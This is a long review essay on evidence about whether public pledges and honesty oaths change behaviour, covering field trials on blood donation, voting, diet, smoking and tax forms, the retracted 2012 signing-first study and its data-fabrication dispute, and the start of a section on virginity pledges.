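Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009), in *When Intentions Go Public*, give the main evidence that an audience can make people less likely to follow through. They start from the idea that people who want to become a certain kind of person collect signs of progress. For a would-be lawyer, those signs might include a degree, a shelf of law books and other people's recognition. If others hear that she intends to read law journals every week, their recognition may make her feel more like a lawyer already, so that she feels less need to read the journals.

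They first asked 49 psychology students to write two study plans for the coming week. The experimenter read some students' plans and told the others that the page was in the questionnaire by mistake and she would throw it away. A week later, students whose plans she had read reported acting on them on 1.9 days on average, compared with 2.7 days for the others. The researchers then measured effort directly. Law students who said they intended to make the most of their educational opportunities worked on practice cases for 41.5 minutes if the experimenter had looked at that answer, and for 45.7 minutes if she hadn't.

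In another experiment, students said they intended to watch recordings of therapy sessions, then could watch a 40-minute one. Those most committed to becoming clinical psychologists watched 28 minutes if the experimenter had noticed their answer and 39 minutes if not. Less committed aspiring clinical psychologists watched about 31 minutes either way. A final experiment, with 24 law students, tested the explanation. Students who told a small group about their career plans felt more like lawyers afterward than those who kept their plans to themselves.

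These samples are small, and the comparison among the most committed students includes only 13 people. Its d of 2.96 is implausibly large for the effect of a glance at a questionnaire. In groups this small, only very large differences reach statistical significance, so significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect. The students also hadn't promised the experimenter anything. As far as they knew, nobody would check what they did next, so they got recognition without risking their reputation.

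### More pledges without more deeds

Publicity can also change who signs. In *Image Concerns in Pledges to Give Blood*, Meyer and Tripodi (2021) invited 614 people waiting for appointments at Bonn's city hall to sign up to give blood over the following weeks. Some answered privately on a tablet and others answered aloud in the crowded waiting room. In private 22% pledged and in public 26% did, a difference that chance could explain. Publicity raised pledging by about 18 percentage points among people who came with friends or family, but by only about 1 point among those who came alone. The difference between the two effects was just significant (p = 0.04), but the two groups may also differ in ways other than whether they had company.

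Meyer and Tripodi checked the blood banks' records and found that one of the 141 people who had pledged and four of the 455 who hadn't went on to give blood. With so few donors, the experiment can't show whether making a pledge public affected donations.

Exley and Naecker (2016), in *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices*, let people agree to give up money if they failed to follow through on a commitment. More people agreed when the choice was public. Meyer and Tripodi report that the commitment was to attend a workshop, and that making the choice public didn't raise attendance.

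Meyer and Tripodi use a simple model of what someone gains by pledging in public:

image benefit = λ × ω × P.

Here λ is how much the person cares about the audience's opinion, ω is how desirable she expects the audience to find generosity, and P is the probability that they will conclude from her pledge that she is generous. Because the terms are multiplied, she gains almost nothing by pledging in front of strangers whose opinion doesn't matter to her, however noble the pledge, and more by pledging in front of friends. She gets this benefit when she pledges, whether or not she later donates.

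Suppose a woman would gain $20 worth of esteem by publicly pledging to give blood. Giving blood would cost her $50 in time and discomfort, and she would lose $100 worth of esteem if the audience learned that she had broken her pledge. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of that, her expected loss from breaking the pledge is $10, so she still gains $10 by pledging and not donating. At a 60% chance, the expected loss is $60, so once she has pledged she would rather give blood. But she would then be $30 worse off than if she had never pledged, so she wouldn't sign if she knew the odds in advance. On these assumptions, people who don't mean to donate will sign when the audience sees only the pledge, but not when it will also see whether they donated.

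Andreoni and Serra-Garcia discuss the possibility that pledges mainly attract "phantom donors", who sign expecting to say no later. However, Meyer and Tripodi cite other work by the same economists in which thank-you cards, sent before people decided whether to donate, greatly reduced the number who broke their pledge. This counts somewhat against the idea that early praise makes people less likely to follow through, although a card also reminds people of their pledge.

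Some people may also dislike the attention. In three studies, Goette and Tripodi found that simply asking people to donate worked at least as well as offering them public recognition. Their survey of blood donors suggested that recognition can backfire with people whom others already see as good citizens. Such people have little reputation to gain and may worry about looking vain.

### When publicity is likely to help

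The homeowners in the energy experiments expected publicity later, so they could still lose face by wasting gas and hadn't yet received credit for saving it. Gollwitzer's students got recognition at once and risked nothing by doing less. In Bonn, strangers in the waiting room could see someone pledge but would never know whether that person gave blood. Publicity therefore seems most likely to help when credit comes after the deed and the audience will find out whether people kept their word. It probably also helps if signatories care what the audience thinks, as the families in Bonn and the borrowed initials suggest.

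This is a weak inference, because the experiments also differ in their tasks, participants and decades. Saving gas is a chore, while studying law is part of becoming a lawyer, so the kind of promise may explain the different results better than the audience does. Jackson's firms also fit the pattern poorly. The newspaper thanked them while the program was still running, and the names-only group saved more gas than the group whose results the whole town could read. Sixteen firms are too few to overturn the pattern, but this was the only one of these experiments to vary whether the public learned the results as well as the names. A better test would randomly assign signatories to two groups. Friends of the first group would learn only about the pledge, and friends of the second would also learn whether the signatory kept it.

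## Size and duration of pledge effects in field trials

Researchers have tested how much pledges change behavior, and for how long, in trials with hotel guests, meat eaters, students, dieters and schoolchildren. Follow-ups range from a few days to three years. Few last a year or more, and those are the hardest to interpret.

### Being asked and agreeing

The effect of being asked to pledge is smaller than the effect on those who agree, because some people refuse to sign. If a town asks 1,000 randomly chosen residents to pledge to recycle and doesn't approach another 1,000, the difference in recycling between the two groups is an average that includes the residents who refused.

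| Group | People | Number who recycle | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked and signed | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Asked and refused | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Everyone asked | 1,000 | 460 | 46% |
| Everyone not asked | 1,000 | 420 | 42% |

The effect of being asked is 46 minus 42, or 4 percentage points. If the request made no difference to the 600 who refused, all 40 of the extra recyclers must be among the 400 who signed, so signing raised their rate by 10 points. In general,

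effect on those who agree = effect of being asked ÷ share who agree.

The town should use the 4-point figure if it is deciding whether to approach another 1,000 people. The 10-point figure is the pledge's effect on people who sign when asked. Most of the 40-point gap between signatories and refusers is due to selection.

The division gives the wrong answer if the request also affects people who refuse. The conversation may still remind a resident who turns down the pledge to put the recycling out, and the estimated effect of signing would then include the effect of the reminder.

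It also requires knowing how many people refuse. Lokhorst's doctoral thesis, in the chapter *Public Commitment Making as a Structural Solution in Social Dilemmas*, notes that nobody knows what share of the population will decline to make a commitment. In one of her experiments, 122 students in Leiden could each give up a tenth of their money to have their group exchange public commitments before contributing to a shared fund, and only 43% chose to. Signing a free pledge is easier, but if 43% of people signed one, the effect on signatories would be more than twice the effect of being asked.

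### Days and weeks

Baca-Motes, Brown and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 2,416 hotel guests, some of whom committed at check-in to behave in an environmentally friendly way during their stay. The guests didn't know about the experiment or that anyone would monitor what they did. Those who made a brief, specific commitment and received a lapel pin to symbolize it were over 25% more likely to hang up at least one towel for reuse. This is a relative increase, so if 60 in 100 guests would have hung up a towel anyway, about 75 would do so after committing.

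This is a large effect for a few words at a front desk, but it comes from the commitment and the pin together. A pin can remind guests of their commitment and make it visible to other people. A campaign that only collects signatures is unlikely to get the same result.

Costa, Schaffner and Prevost (2018), in *Walking the walk?*, worked with an environmental group that was recruiting young voters on college campuses in 2016. They randomly chose the shifts on which canvassers asked people to sign a pledge to vote. On the other shifts, canvassers asked people to sign a card requesting a reminder about the election. The researchers then looked up both groups in official voter records, so they didn't have to rely on people to say truthfully whether they had voted.

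In Colorado's general election, 65.0% of those who had signed the pledge voted, compared with 60.8% of those who had signed the reminder card. In Pennsylvania's primary, turnout was 15.1% in the pledge group and 15.7% in the reminder group. Canvassers had met most of the Pennsylvania recruits after the registration deadline, and many of them couldn't vote. Among those who could, turnout was 39.1% in the pledge group and 34.6% in the reminder group, a difference that chance could explain. The pledge group's overall turnout was slightly lower because only 39% of its members could vote, compared with 45% of the reminder group.

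Costa and colleagues combined the data from Colorado and Pennsylvania, leaving out people who couldn't have voted in those states, and estimated that the pledge raised turnout by 3.7 percentage points (confidence interval 1.0 to 6.4). For people with no record of voting before, the estimate was 5.6 points. After pledging, previous voters' turnout hardly changed in Colorado and was slightly lower in Pennsylvania. Pledges may therefore have a larger effect on people who haven't yet formed a habit of voting, although the difference between new and previous voters fell just short of statistical significance in each state.

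Everyone in this experiment signed a card, so the 3.7 points estimates the pledge's effect on people who agree to sign, as long as the same sort of people signed both cards. Pledge shifts brought in about as many recruits as expected from the number of shifts, which gives no sign that the pledge put many people off. Both groups also got a mailing shortly before the election. The pledge group's mailing included their own pledge and told them to remember it, so the estimate combines the effects of the promise and the reminder.

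Just getting people to say what they will do seems to have less effect. In earlier election experiments that Costa and colleagues review, asking people whether they would vote had no effect in the 2000 presidential primary and a weak effect in Pennsylvania's 2008 primary. In 2008, also asking what time they would vote and where they would be coming from worked better.

Unlike a pledge to vote, a pledge about food has to be kept at every meal. Faunalytics' *Does Meat-Free Pledging Work?* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 325 people in Britain, Germany and Australia to a pledge group or a control group. They asked the pledge group to do their best to eat no meat for 28 days, and participants used their phones to record what they ate. The pledge group ate less meat than the control group in all three countries, and craved it more. A month after the trial ended, the pledge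 no longer had any effect on how much meat people ate or on their attitudes to it.

The pledge in that trial covered only 28 days, so participants who went back to eating meat afterward didn't break it. But the pledge didn't start a lasting habit, as some campaigners hope short pledges will. The result also gives little support to self-perception theory, because four weeks of eating less meat should have been enough to change how people saw themselves.

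### Months

Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment and Behavior Change*, pooled environmental studies in which researchers had asked people to commit to some behavior. They describe the results as mixed but conclude that commitments do change behavior in both the short and the long term, especially when the comparison is with a control group. But people in a control group often receive nothing at all. If the people who commit also get a leaflet, a visit or feedback on their progress, the difference between the groups includes the effects of those extras as well as the commitment. Lokhorst and colleagues also say that researchers need a better understanding of why commitments work.

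Studies of weight loss have the same problem. *The effect of commitment-making on weight loss and behaviour change in adults* (Coupe, Peters and colleagues, 2019) covers ten trials, with 1,320 participants, in which overweight people made a witnessed commitment with no money at stake. In three randomized trials with 409 people, those in programs that included a written contract lost 1.5 kg more than the control groups over periods of up to six months (confidence interval 0.7 to 2.4).

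But the control groups in these three trials got little or no help. The programs gave people a contract along with goals, feedback, social support and ways to track their own behavior. The 1.5 kg is the combined effect of all of these, and the contract might account for most of it or none.

Only two of the ten studies compared the same program with and without a commitment. In a 1980 study of 76 people, the two groups lost 4.5% and 3.7% of their weight, a difference that chance could explain, while people waiting for treatment lost 0.3%. The program worked, but there was no clear sign that the contract added anything. In the other study, of 211 women in India, those who had committed publicly scored 89% on meeting their weight-loss goals after six months, compared with 81% for those who hadn't. The researchers excluded women who didn't consent to the publicity, so the result may not apply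 to people who would rather keep their weight private.

A Danish workplace trial shows how selection can bias even a randomized study. Participants made a pledge through a website or app, and those in the weight-loss subgroup lost 2.4 kg more than the control group. But the control group had no such subgroup, so Coupe and colleagues had to compare people trying to lose weight with everyone in the control group. They left this trial out of their pooled estimate. Its larger effect is what one would expect if the subgroup was simply more motivated to lose weight.

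What people promised to do may matter too. In two of the trials, the contracts included exercise goals, and participants were no more active four to six months later, but they reported eating better. In one of these trials, women in the contract program cut their intake by 274 calories a day, compared with 69 in the control group. Coupe and colleagues suggest that people may concentrate on diet because it takes weight off faster. It may also be easier to exaggerate on a food questionnaire than on a pedometer, although participants also lost weight, which was measured on scales.

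### A year or more

Two of the weight-loss trials followed their 302 participants for 12 months. At that point the contract groups had lost 1.7 kg more than the control groups, with a confidence interval of 0.01 to 3.4 kg, so any lasting benefit could be close to zero.

Most of those 302 people came from a single trial of American women, who received telephone support at home. The other trial had only 48 participants and charged a $195 course fee and a $50 deposit, which may have made people try harder. Coupe and colleagues also judged that its method of assigning people to groups carried a high risk of bias. Two trials are too few to tell whether the effect would be the same for men, in other countries or in a program without telephone calls. A third trial with a poor result could erase the pooled effect. Several other studies didn't report their results fully enough to be pooled, and may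 have left out the less impressive ones.

One of those other studies suggests that continued contact matters more than the contract. All participants signed a contract to exercise, but some also attended a group program while the rest had little contact with anyone. When treatment ended, those in the group program had lost 3.7 kg and the others 2.1 kg. At 12 months, the losses were 2.0 kg and 1.9 kg.

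Trials of pledges not to smoke are larger. In the Smokefree Class Competition, which began in Finland and spread across Europe, pupils mostly aged 11 to 14 promise as a class not to smoke for six months. They regularly report whether they have kept the promise, and the class can win prizes if at least 90% of its pupils are non-smokers at the end. Pupils therefore have watching classmates, a fixed end date and a possible reward to help them keep the pledge.

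Reviewers have disagreed about whether the smoke-free class competition works. *Meta-analysis on the effects of the smoke-free class competition on smoking prevention* (2012) pooled five studies with 16,302 pupils and found a risk ratio of 0.86, meaning that pupils in the competition were 14% less likely to be smoking at the last follow-up. *Do incentives help keep young people from starting to smoke* (2017), from the medical review organization Cochrane, pooled three randomized trials with 3,056 pupils who hadn't smoked at the start and found a risk ratio of 1.00, which means no effect.

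This is partly because the earlier review counted current smokers and included studies that weren't randomized, while Cochrane's main estimate used only randomized trials and counted pupils who started smoking. Cochrane also allowed for the fact that classmates tend to behave alike, so 25 pupils from one class provide less information than 25 from different schools. After this adjustment, the 3,056 pupils counted as only 1,107, and the benefit in the one study that had found a significant effect was no longer significant. Cochrane's confidence interval runs from 0.84 to 1.19, which just includes the earlier review's estimate of 0.86. Cochrane therefore found no evidence of a benefit, though a modest one remains possible.

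A German trial with 3,490 pupils in 84 schools may help explain the disagreement. *Effects of Smokefree Class Competition 1 year after the end of intervention* (2010) reports surveys 7, 12 and 19 months after the start. If their class took part, pupils who were already occasional smokers smoked less often at 7 and 12 months, and pupils who had experimented with cigarettes were less likely to become established smokers. A review that counts only new smokers would miss these benefits, because these pupils had already tried smoking.

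The prizes may also lead some pupils to lie, because admitting to smoking could lose their class a trip abroad. *Evidence reviews for Smokefree Class Competitions* (2021), written for NICE, the body that issues health guidance in England, raises this concern and notes that between 8% and 70% of pupils dropped out of the studies. NICE's committee saw some evidence that fewer non-smokers took up smoking, but had little confidence in it. The committee considered advising schools against the competition, but decided there wasn't enough evidence of harm and made no recommendation either way.

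Researchers in Sweden tested a much longer promise. In a program called Tobacco-Free Duo, pupils aged 12 or 13 sign a contract with an adult of their choice, and both promise to stay off tobacco until the pupil finishes compulsory school three years later. The researchers randomly assigned 34 schools to the full program or to its classroom lessons alone. *Evaluation of the Swedish school-based program "tobacco-free DUO"* (Beeres, Arnö and colleagues, 2022) reports that after 21 months, pupils in the full program were 3.1 percentage points more likely never to have tried a cigarette. The risk ratio was 1.03 (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.08), so there may have been no effect.

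*Effect of a multicomponent school-based intervention with parental involvement on socioeconomic inequalities* (Beeres, Galanti and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the results after three years by how many of a pupil's parents had a university degree.

| Parents with a degree | Never tried a cigarette, full program | Never tried a cigarette, lessons only | Difference in points (confidence interval) |
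|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73.5% | 70.3% | 3.2 (−7.3 to 13.7) |
| One | 83.5% | 73.9% | 9.6 (2.0 to 17.3) |
| Both | 88.0% | 81.6% | 6.4 (0.0 to 12.9) |

Together, these figures come to about 83% in the full program and 76% with lessons only. A 7-point difference after three years would be impressive for a contract signed at age 12. It is also larger than the difference at 21 months, so the effect shows no sign of fading.

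There are good reasons to doubt this result, though. Only 1,180 of the 1,776 pupils who answered the first survey are in this analysis. Umeå University's *Topas*, a page about the trial, attributes the higher-than-expected dropout to the pandemic and a change in data protection law, and says it weakened the results. Among the pupils who remained, about 12% in the lessons-only schools had friends who smoked at the start, compared with 9% in the full program. Pupils in the full program could also enter a yearly prize draw if they declared themselves tobacco-free, which gave them some reason to hide their smoking. And the contract was one of six parts of the program, so the whole difference can't be attributed to it.

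The researchers also tried to isolate the contract's effect by looking only at pupils in the full program. Those who kept a contract with the same adult for three years were 15% more likely never to have smoked than those who never signed one. But pupils chose whether to sign, and as Beeres and colleagues point out, boys, pupils who had already used tobacco, and pupils whose friends or parents smoked were much less likely to do so. The all-schools comparison, which keeps every pupil in the group their school was assigned to, implies a figure of about 9%.

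The final Swedish survey took place just as the contracts were ending, so it can't show whether pupils stayed off tobacco after their promise ended. The meat trial and the class competitions continued after the promise had expired, and neither gives much reason to think that the effect lasts. If a pledge works mainly while it is in force, an open-ended pledge might have an advantage over a 28-day one. These trials can't settle that, because every follow-up of adults ended within about a year and none tested a promise meant to last for decades.

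## Signatures and honesty oaths: the retracted study and later tests

Tax returns and insurance forms usually end with a signed statement that the information is true, a promise that only has to last as long as it takes to fill in the form. The best-known research on such statements is a 2012 paper about where on the form people sign. The journal retracted it in 2021 after other researchers found fabricated data in the paper. Because the study tested only the placement of the signature, its retraction does not remove the scientific support for pledges in general.

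### Signing first

Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman argued in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (2012) that a signature at the bottom of a form comes too late, because a dishonest person has already written the false number and found a way to excuse it. They reasoned that signing at the top should make people think about their own moral standards just before they get a chance to lie, much as witnesses in court swear to tell the truth before they testify.

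In their first experiment, 101 people, mostly students, had five minutes to solve up to 20 number puzzles for $1 each. They then reported their earnings on a mock tax form, paid 20% tax on them and claimed travel expenses. They had no reason to think anyone could check their scores, but hidden codes let the researchers match each form to its worksheet. One group signed at the top of the form to declare that it was correct, another signed at the bottom, and the rest didn't sign.

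| Reported result | Signed at the top | Signed at the bottom | Didn't sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who overstated their score | 37% | 79% | 64% |
| Average number of puzzles overstated | 0.8 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Average travel expenses claimed | $5.27 | $9.62 | $8.45 |

On these figures, moving the signature from the bottom to the top cut the share of people who cheated by more than half, and signing at the bottom, as is usual, was no better than no signature.

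The second experiment had 60 participants, higher pay per puzzle and a 50% tax. Of those who signed first, 37% overstated their scores, compared with 63% of those who signed last. Participants then filled in the missing letters of some words, three of which could be completed with an ethical word. One ended in "ral", for example, and could become "moral" or "rural". People who had signed first gave an average of 1.4 ethical words, compared with 0.9 for those who had signed last. Shu and colleagues took this as evidence that signing first had put ethics on people's minds.

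In the third experiment, a car insurance company asked customers to report their odometer readings. Customers had a reason to understate them because people who drive less pay lower premiums. Half signed "I promise that the information I am providing is true" at the top of the form, and half signed it at the bottom. The researchers subtracted each car's previous reading from the new one. Across 13,488 forms, customers who signed first appeared to have driven 26,098 miles per car, compared with 23,671 for those who signed last. The researchers estimated that this gap of about 2,400 miles was worth at least $48 a year in premiums per car.

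Peer-reviewed publications had cited the 2012 paper 345 times by the time Kristal, Whillans and colleagues reexamined the idea in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020). Governments were also interested. A local authority in Britain had compared signatures at the top and bottom of a form and found no significant difference. Whillans had worked with a local government that spent six months and $15,000 of staff time trying to move signatures to the top.

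### Six failed replications

Kristal, Whillans and Bazerman wanted to use the 2012 result to reduce cheating online. In five experiments with 4,559 people, participants rolled dice or unscrambled words and could earn more by exaggerating their results. Some of the word puzzles had no solution, so anyone who reported solving too many had to be lying. Signing first made no difference in any of the five experiments, whether people signed on paper or on a screen.

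They then asked the rest of the 2012 team to join them in repeating that paper's first experiment, with 1,235 people in two groups. They preregistered the analysis and found no significant effect on the share of people who cheated, how much they cheated or the expenses they claimed. In 2012 the effect on overstated puzzles was very large (d = 1.05). This time the groups differed by about 0.04, and the confidence interval ruled out a difference larger than 0.15 in the predicted direction.

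All five original authors co-authored the 2020 paper with Kristal and Whillans. In *When We're Wrong, It's Our Responsibility as Scientists to Say So*, published in Scientific American, they advised policymakers to stop moving signatures to the top of forms.

While preparing the paper, they also looked again at the insurance experiment and found that the two groups had differed before anyone signed.

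| Average odometer reading | Signed at the top | Signed at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 59,693 | 75,035 |
| On the experiment's form | 85,791 | 98,705 |
| Miles driven in between | 26,098 | 23,671 |

The earlier readings work as a placebo test because the signature could not have affected them. With over 13,000 customers, random assignment should have made the two groups' averages nearly equal before the experiment. Instead, they differed by about 15,300 miles, more than six times the effect that the 2012 paper had credited to the signature. Kristal and colleagues suspected that the randomization had failed or never happened. They posted the data online, which let others check it.

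### Two fonts and a random number generator

A group of anonymous researchers downloaded the file and took their findings to Data Colada, a blog by the behavioral scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons. In August 2021 the blog described four anomalies in the insurance data.

One was that every distance between 0 and 50,000 miles was about equally common. In any real group of drivers, most drive a moderate amount and a few drive very little or a great deal. In the data, 1,313 customers had driven their first car 40,000 to 45,000 miles and 1,339 had driven it 45,000 to 50,000, but nobody had driven it more than 50,000. Generating random numbers between 0 and 50,000 in a spreadsheet would produce this pattern.

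The new readings also showed no sign of rounding. People often round large numbers when writing them by hand, and many of the earlier readings ended in 00 or 000. On the experiment's forms, those endings were no more common than any others.

The earlier readings for customers' first cars were also in two fonts, with exactly 6,744 in Calibri and 6,744 in Cambria. Customers in Calibri seemed to have twins in Cambria whose readings were higher by less than 1,000 miles. For example, 22 of the customers in Calibri had four cars, and each had a twin in Cambria who matched on all four. In a million simulations, the two halves of the file were never this similar by chance. Somebody had apparently copied half the customers to double the sample, adding a random number of up to 1,000 to each reading to disguise the copies.

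Rounding supported that explanation. The earlier readings in Calibri were often round numbers and those in Cambria weren't, as would happen if somebody had added random amounts to the originals.

Data Colada was certain that somebody had fabricated the data but couldn't tell from the file who had. Ariely had told the bloggers that he was the only author in contact with the insurer, which left Ariely, someone in his laboratory or someone at the insurer as the possible fabricator. The file's properties listed Ariely as its creator. In the version he emailed to Mazar in 2011, the effect ran in the wrong direction. When she asked about it, he replied that he had accidentally switched the groups' labels while preparing the file, and she switched them back.

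*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the retraction notice on September 13, 2021, according to Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors disclose who collected the data for their joint papers. Ariely has denied fabricating anything and said the insurer collected and prepared the data before sending it to him. In 2024 he said that an investigation by Duke University, his employer, had found no evidence that he falsified data or knowingly used false data.

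A second paper by Ariely has since been retracted. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that a psychology journal withdrew an influential 2002 paper on deadlines, days after Data Colada published evidence of tampering. Ariely responded that his records and memory of the experiments weren't enough to explain the anomalies, according to Ynet's *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* (2026).

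### The dispute over the first experiment

Gino had run the first laboratory experiment but had nothing to do with the insurance data. In June 2023, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson argued in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* that someone had tampered with the laboratory data too.

Its spreadsheet seemed to be sorted by group and then by participant number, except for a few rows that were duplicated or out of place. The two groups that signed had eight such rows, which included some of the most extreme expense claims in their groups and all favored the hypothesis. Excel keeps a hidden record of the order in which it calculates formulas, which can show where a row was before someone moved it. Participant 7, for instance, was in the group that signed at the bottom, but the record placed that row between participants 3 and 10 in the group that didn't sign. Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that somebody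 had moved rows between groups by hand.

Harvard, where Gino was a professor, hired a forensic firm, which checked the data more directly by comparing the published version with a file from the research assistant who had helped with the study. Simonsohn and colleagues' *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5* (2023) summarizes the results, which became public through Gino's lawsuit. The firm could match only 90 of the 101 participants on both number and group, and every participant number that the bloggers had flagged was among the 11 it couldn't match. It also reported that 52% of the responses contained entries that somebody had changed for no apparent reason.

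Gino denies falsifying data. In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, she accuses the bloggers of choosing rows that suited them. By her count, ten rows across all three groups were duplicated or out of order, and those ten show no significant effect. She suggests that assistants typed in the results from stacks of paper, some of it misfiled. She also points out that Excel can reorder its hidden record without any tampering, and that 67 of the 101 rows were out of order in that record.

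These are reasonable objections to relying on row order and the hidden record, but they don't explain why so many values differed from those in the assistant's file. Gino also says she had no motive to tamper with the ten rows, because the study's results hold without them. But removing altered data doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Simonsohn and colleagues give the example of someone who records die rolls and changes every six to a one. If an investigator then deletes the altered rolls, the average will still be too low, because no sixes are left.

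In October 2023, Gino announced that she had found a file matching the published results and that Harvard had investigated the wrong one. Harvard alleges that she fabricated this file and backdated it. Simonsohn's *Metadata Falsificada* (2026) describes a report by Harvard's forensic expert, though Simonsohn isn't a neutral observer, since Gino has sued him too. According to that report, the assistant emailed the finished data on Friday, July 16, 2010, and Gino saved it on Saturday evening. By Sunday afternoon, the report says, she had sent her coauthors results from a version with 101 participants instead of 98 and many altered values. Gino has sworn in an affidavit that the file she found is genuine and that neither she nor anyone acting for her created a backdated one. The Harvard Crimson reported her lawyer's statement that Harvard's forensic firm "was unable to conclude fraud".

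Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after an internal investigation found falsified data in her research (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*). She had sued the university in August 2023, and in early November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims without a trial. He upheld Harvard's power to revoke her tenure but emphasized that he hadn't decided whether she committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*).

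Later that month, Gino asked the judge to reconsider her breach of contract claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). The court also has not yet ruled on Harvard's counterclaim for defamation or its request for sanctions over evidence that Harvard accuses her of destroying.

### What the retraction removes

The retraction removes the evidence for one claim, that people fill in a form more honestly if they sign it at the top instead of the bottom. The claim could still be true even though the data were fabricated, but six replication experiments with 5,794 people found no effect, which is a reason to think it is false or that any effect is too small to matter.

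None of this shows whether a signed promise is better than no promise. Kristal and colleagues explicitly left that question open, and they had little evidence on it. In the dice experiment, people who signed were no more honest than people who didn't. In an experiment that the 2012 team ran but left out of their paper, signing first did reduce cheating compared with not signing. Given the problems with the team's other experiments, that result needs an independent replication before it deserves much weight.

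Participants in the 2012 paper signed a form and filled it in within minutes, so the paper was never evidence about promises that people have to keep for years. Neither its original findings nor its retraction should be cited as evidence for or against a lifetime pledge.

### Whether honesty oaths work at all

Zickfeld, Karg and colleagues, in *Committed Dishonesty*, pooled 226 results comparing people who promised to be honest with people who made no promise. The results came from 91 articles and covered 40,972 participants in 23 countries. Oaths and pledges increased honesty by 0.27 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.38), a small effect that publication bias has probably inflated somewhat.

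The same meta-analysis found that feeling committed to other people made participants less honest, by 0.22 standard deviations. Many of these experiments let people lie together with a partner or on behalf of a group. So promising to behave well and being loyal to colleagues may have opposite effects of similar size. But the loyalty result may not be reliable. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a series of experiments that used nearly the same oath throughout, and commitment to another individual had no effect on dishonesty. The oath reduced dishonesty by only 0.13 standard deviations overall, about half the meta-analysis's estimate for promises, and increased it in one experiment.

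Janis Zickfeld led a much larger experiment to find out how much an oath's wording matters. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025) tested 21 oaths, proposed and selected by 44 researchers, on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. According to IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, participants earned money by sorting numbers and paid tax only on the income they chose to report, so they could keep more by lying. Some took one of the oaths beforehand and others took none.

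Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The other 11 had no clear benefit. If none of the 21 worked, we would expect at most about one to look significantly helpful by chance, so at least some of the ten must work. The 8.5-point estimate is probably a little too high, because the best result out of 21 is likely to be partly luck.

Nearly half of these oaths worked, even though researchers had written them for the participants. Charness and Dufwenberg's ready-made promise had no effect, so this result is more encouraging for campaigns. However, in the tax game, people only had to report a number truthfully, moments after promising to.

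An oath's effect may also depend on who gains from the lie. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* describes a game in which one player sends another a message that may be false. Offering players a truth-telling oath cut the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, though this difference wasn't quite statistically significant. Lies that benefited the sender at the other player's expense fell by more than half. The oath had much less effect on lies that benefited both players.

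### Tax returns and exams

*Honesty pledges*, by Peer, Mazar and colleagues, describes several field trials of declarations where more money is at stake. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, ran a 12-month randomized trial in which businesses had to declare, before filling in a digital value-added tax return, that the information they gave would be correct. HMRC reported an extra £200 million in revenue from 1.5 million businesses, or about £133 each, for a one-off cost of £8,000.

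That is a large return, but the declaration also made businesses acknowledge that they could face fines and prosecution for giving false information. We can't tell from the trial whether the promise to be honest or the threat of penalties made them more careful.

A US government trial tested a plain promise with no threat. Some companies that sell to the federal government had to promise at the top of an online form that their sales figures were true. Their median reported sales were $445 higher than those of companies that saw no such promise, and the government collected an extra $1.59 million in fees in a single quarter. Because the trial compared a promise with no promise, it didn't test where the signature should go, although it is sometimes cited in support of signing first.

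In Guatemala, however, an honesty declaration didn't affect what taxpayers reported. The tax authority put it in a pop-up window that they had to clear before they could reach their return. Researchers tried other messages in the same window, including some that had worked in other countries, and none of them had an effect either. Taxpayers may have clicked through without reading them.

Cagala and colleagues (2021) asked some students to sign a declaration of honesty for an exam and estimated that these students cheated more than those who hadn't signed. They suggested that the request made students think cheating was common. If so, a pledge can weaken the norm it is meant to support by implying that people wouldn't behave well without it. But this is only a possible explanation for a single result, and most experiments on honesty oaths suggest that they reduce dishonesty.

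### From one task to the next

Peer and colleagues also ran four online experiments with more than 5,000 people to see how the way people make a pledge affects whether they keep it. Ariely and Mazar are among the authors, but the team preregistered all four studies and posted the data. Participants searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to ten and were paid for each pair they reported finding. Some first promised to report only pairs they had carefully checked.

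Reading the pledge and agreeing to it mostly had no effect. Copying it out by hand made people more honest, and in one experiment signing it with a first name or initials worked about as well. This fits Deutsch and Gerard's finding about written judgments.

The last of the four experiments comes closest to measuring how long an honesty pledge lasts. Participants did two tasks with a short delay between them. Among those who had only read the pledge, any effect had worn off by the second task. The effect lasted longer among those who had copied the pledge out, and asking people to pledge again helped keep it from fading. The delay was too short for us to learn much about promises that have to last for years. HMRC's trial ran for 12 months, but businesses saw the declaration whenever they started a return, so each promise had to last only until they finished the form.

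## Who signs: selection and group identity in virginity pledges

The honesty pledges in those experiments had to last only a few minutes, but a pledge to remain a virgin until marriage has to last much longer. In 1988, Americans married an average of about 12 years after reaching sexual maturity. Researchers have mostly compared teenagers who took the pledge with those who didn't, and they disagree about whether it delays sex. Much of the disagreement is about selection, since pledgers tend to be more religious to begin with.

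### The pledge and the survey

The Southern Baptist Church started the first virginity pledge program, True Love Waits, in 1993, and other Protestant and Catholic groups soon wrote their own versions. Teenagers pledged in youth groups, at schools and at stadium rallies, often after a short course on abstinence. They could also buy rings, books and music that showed they had pledged. By 1995, about 2.5 million American adolescents had pledged. The federal government spent more than $200 million on abstinence programs in 2008 and, as Rosenbaum points out, judged them successful if they produced many pledgers, regardless of what those pledgers did later.

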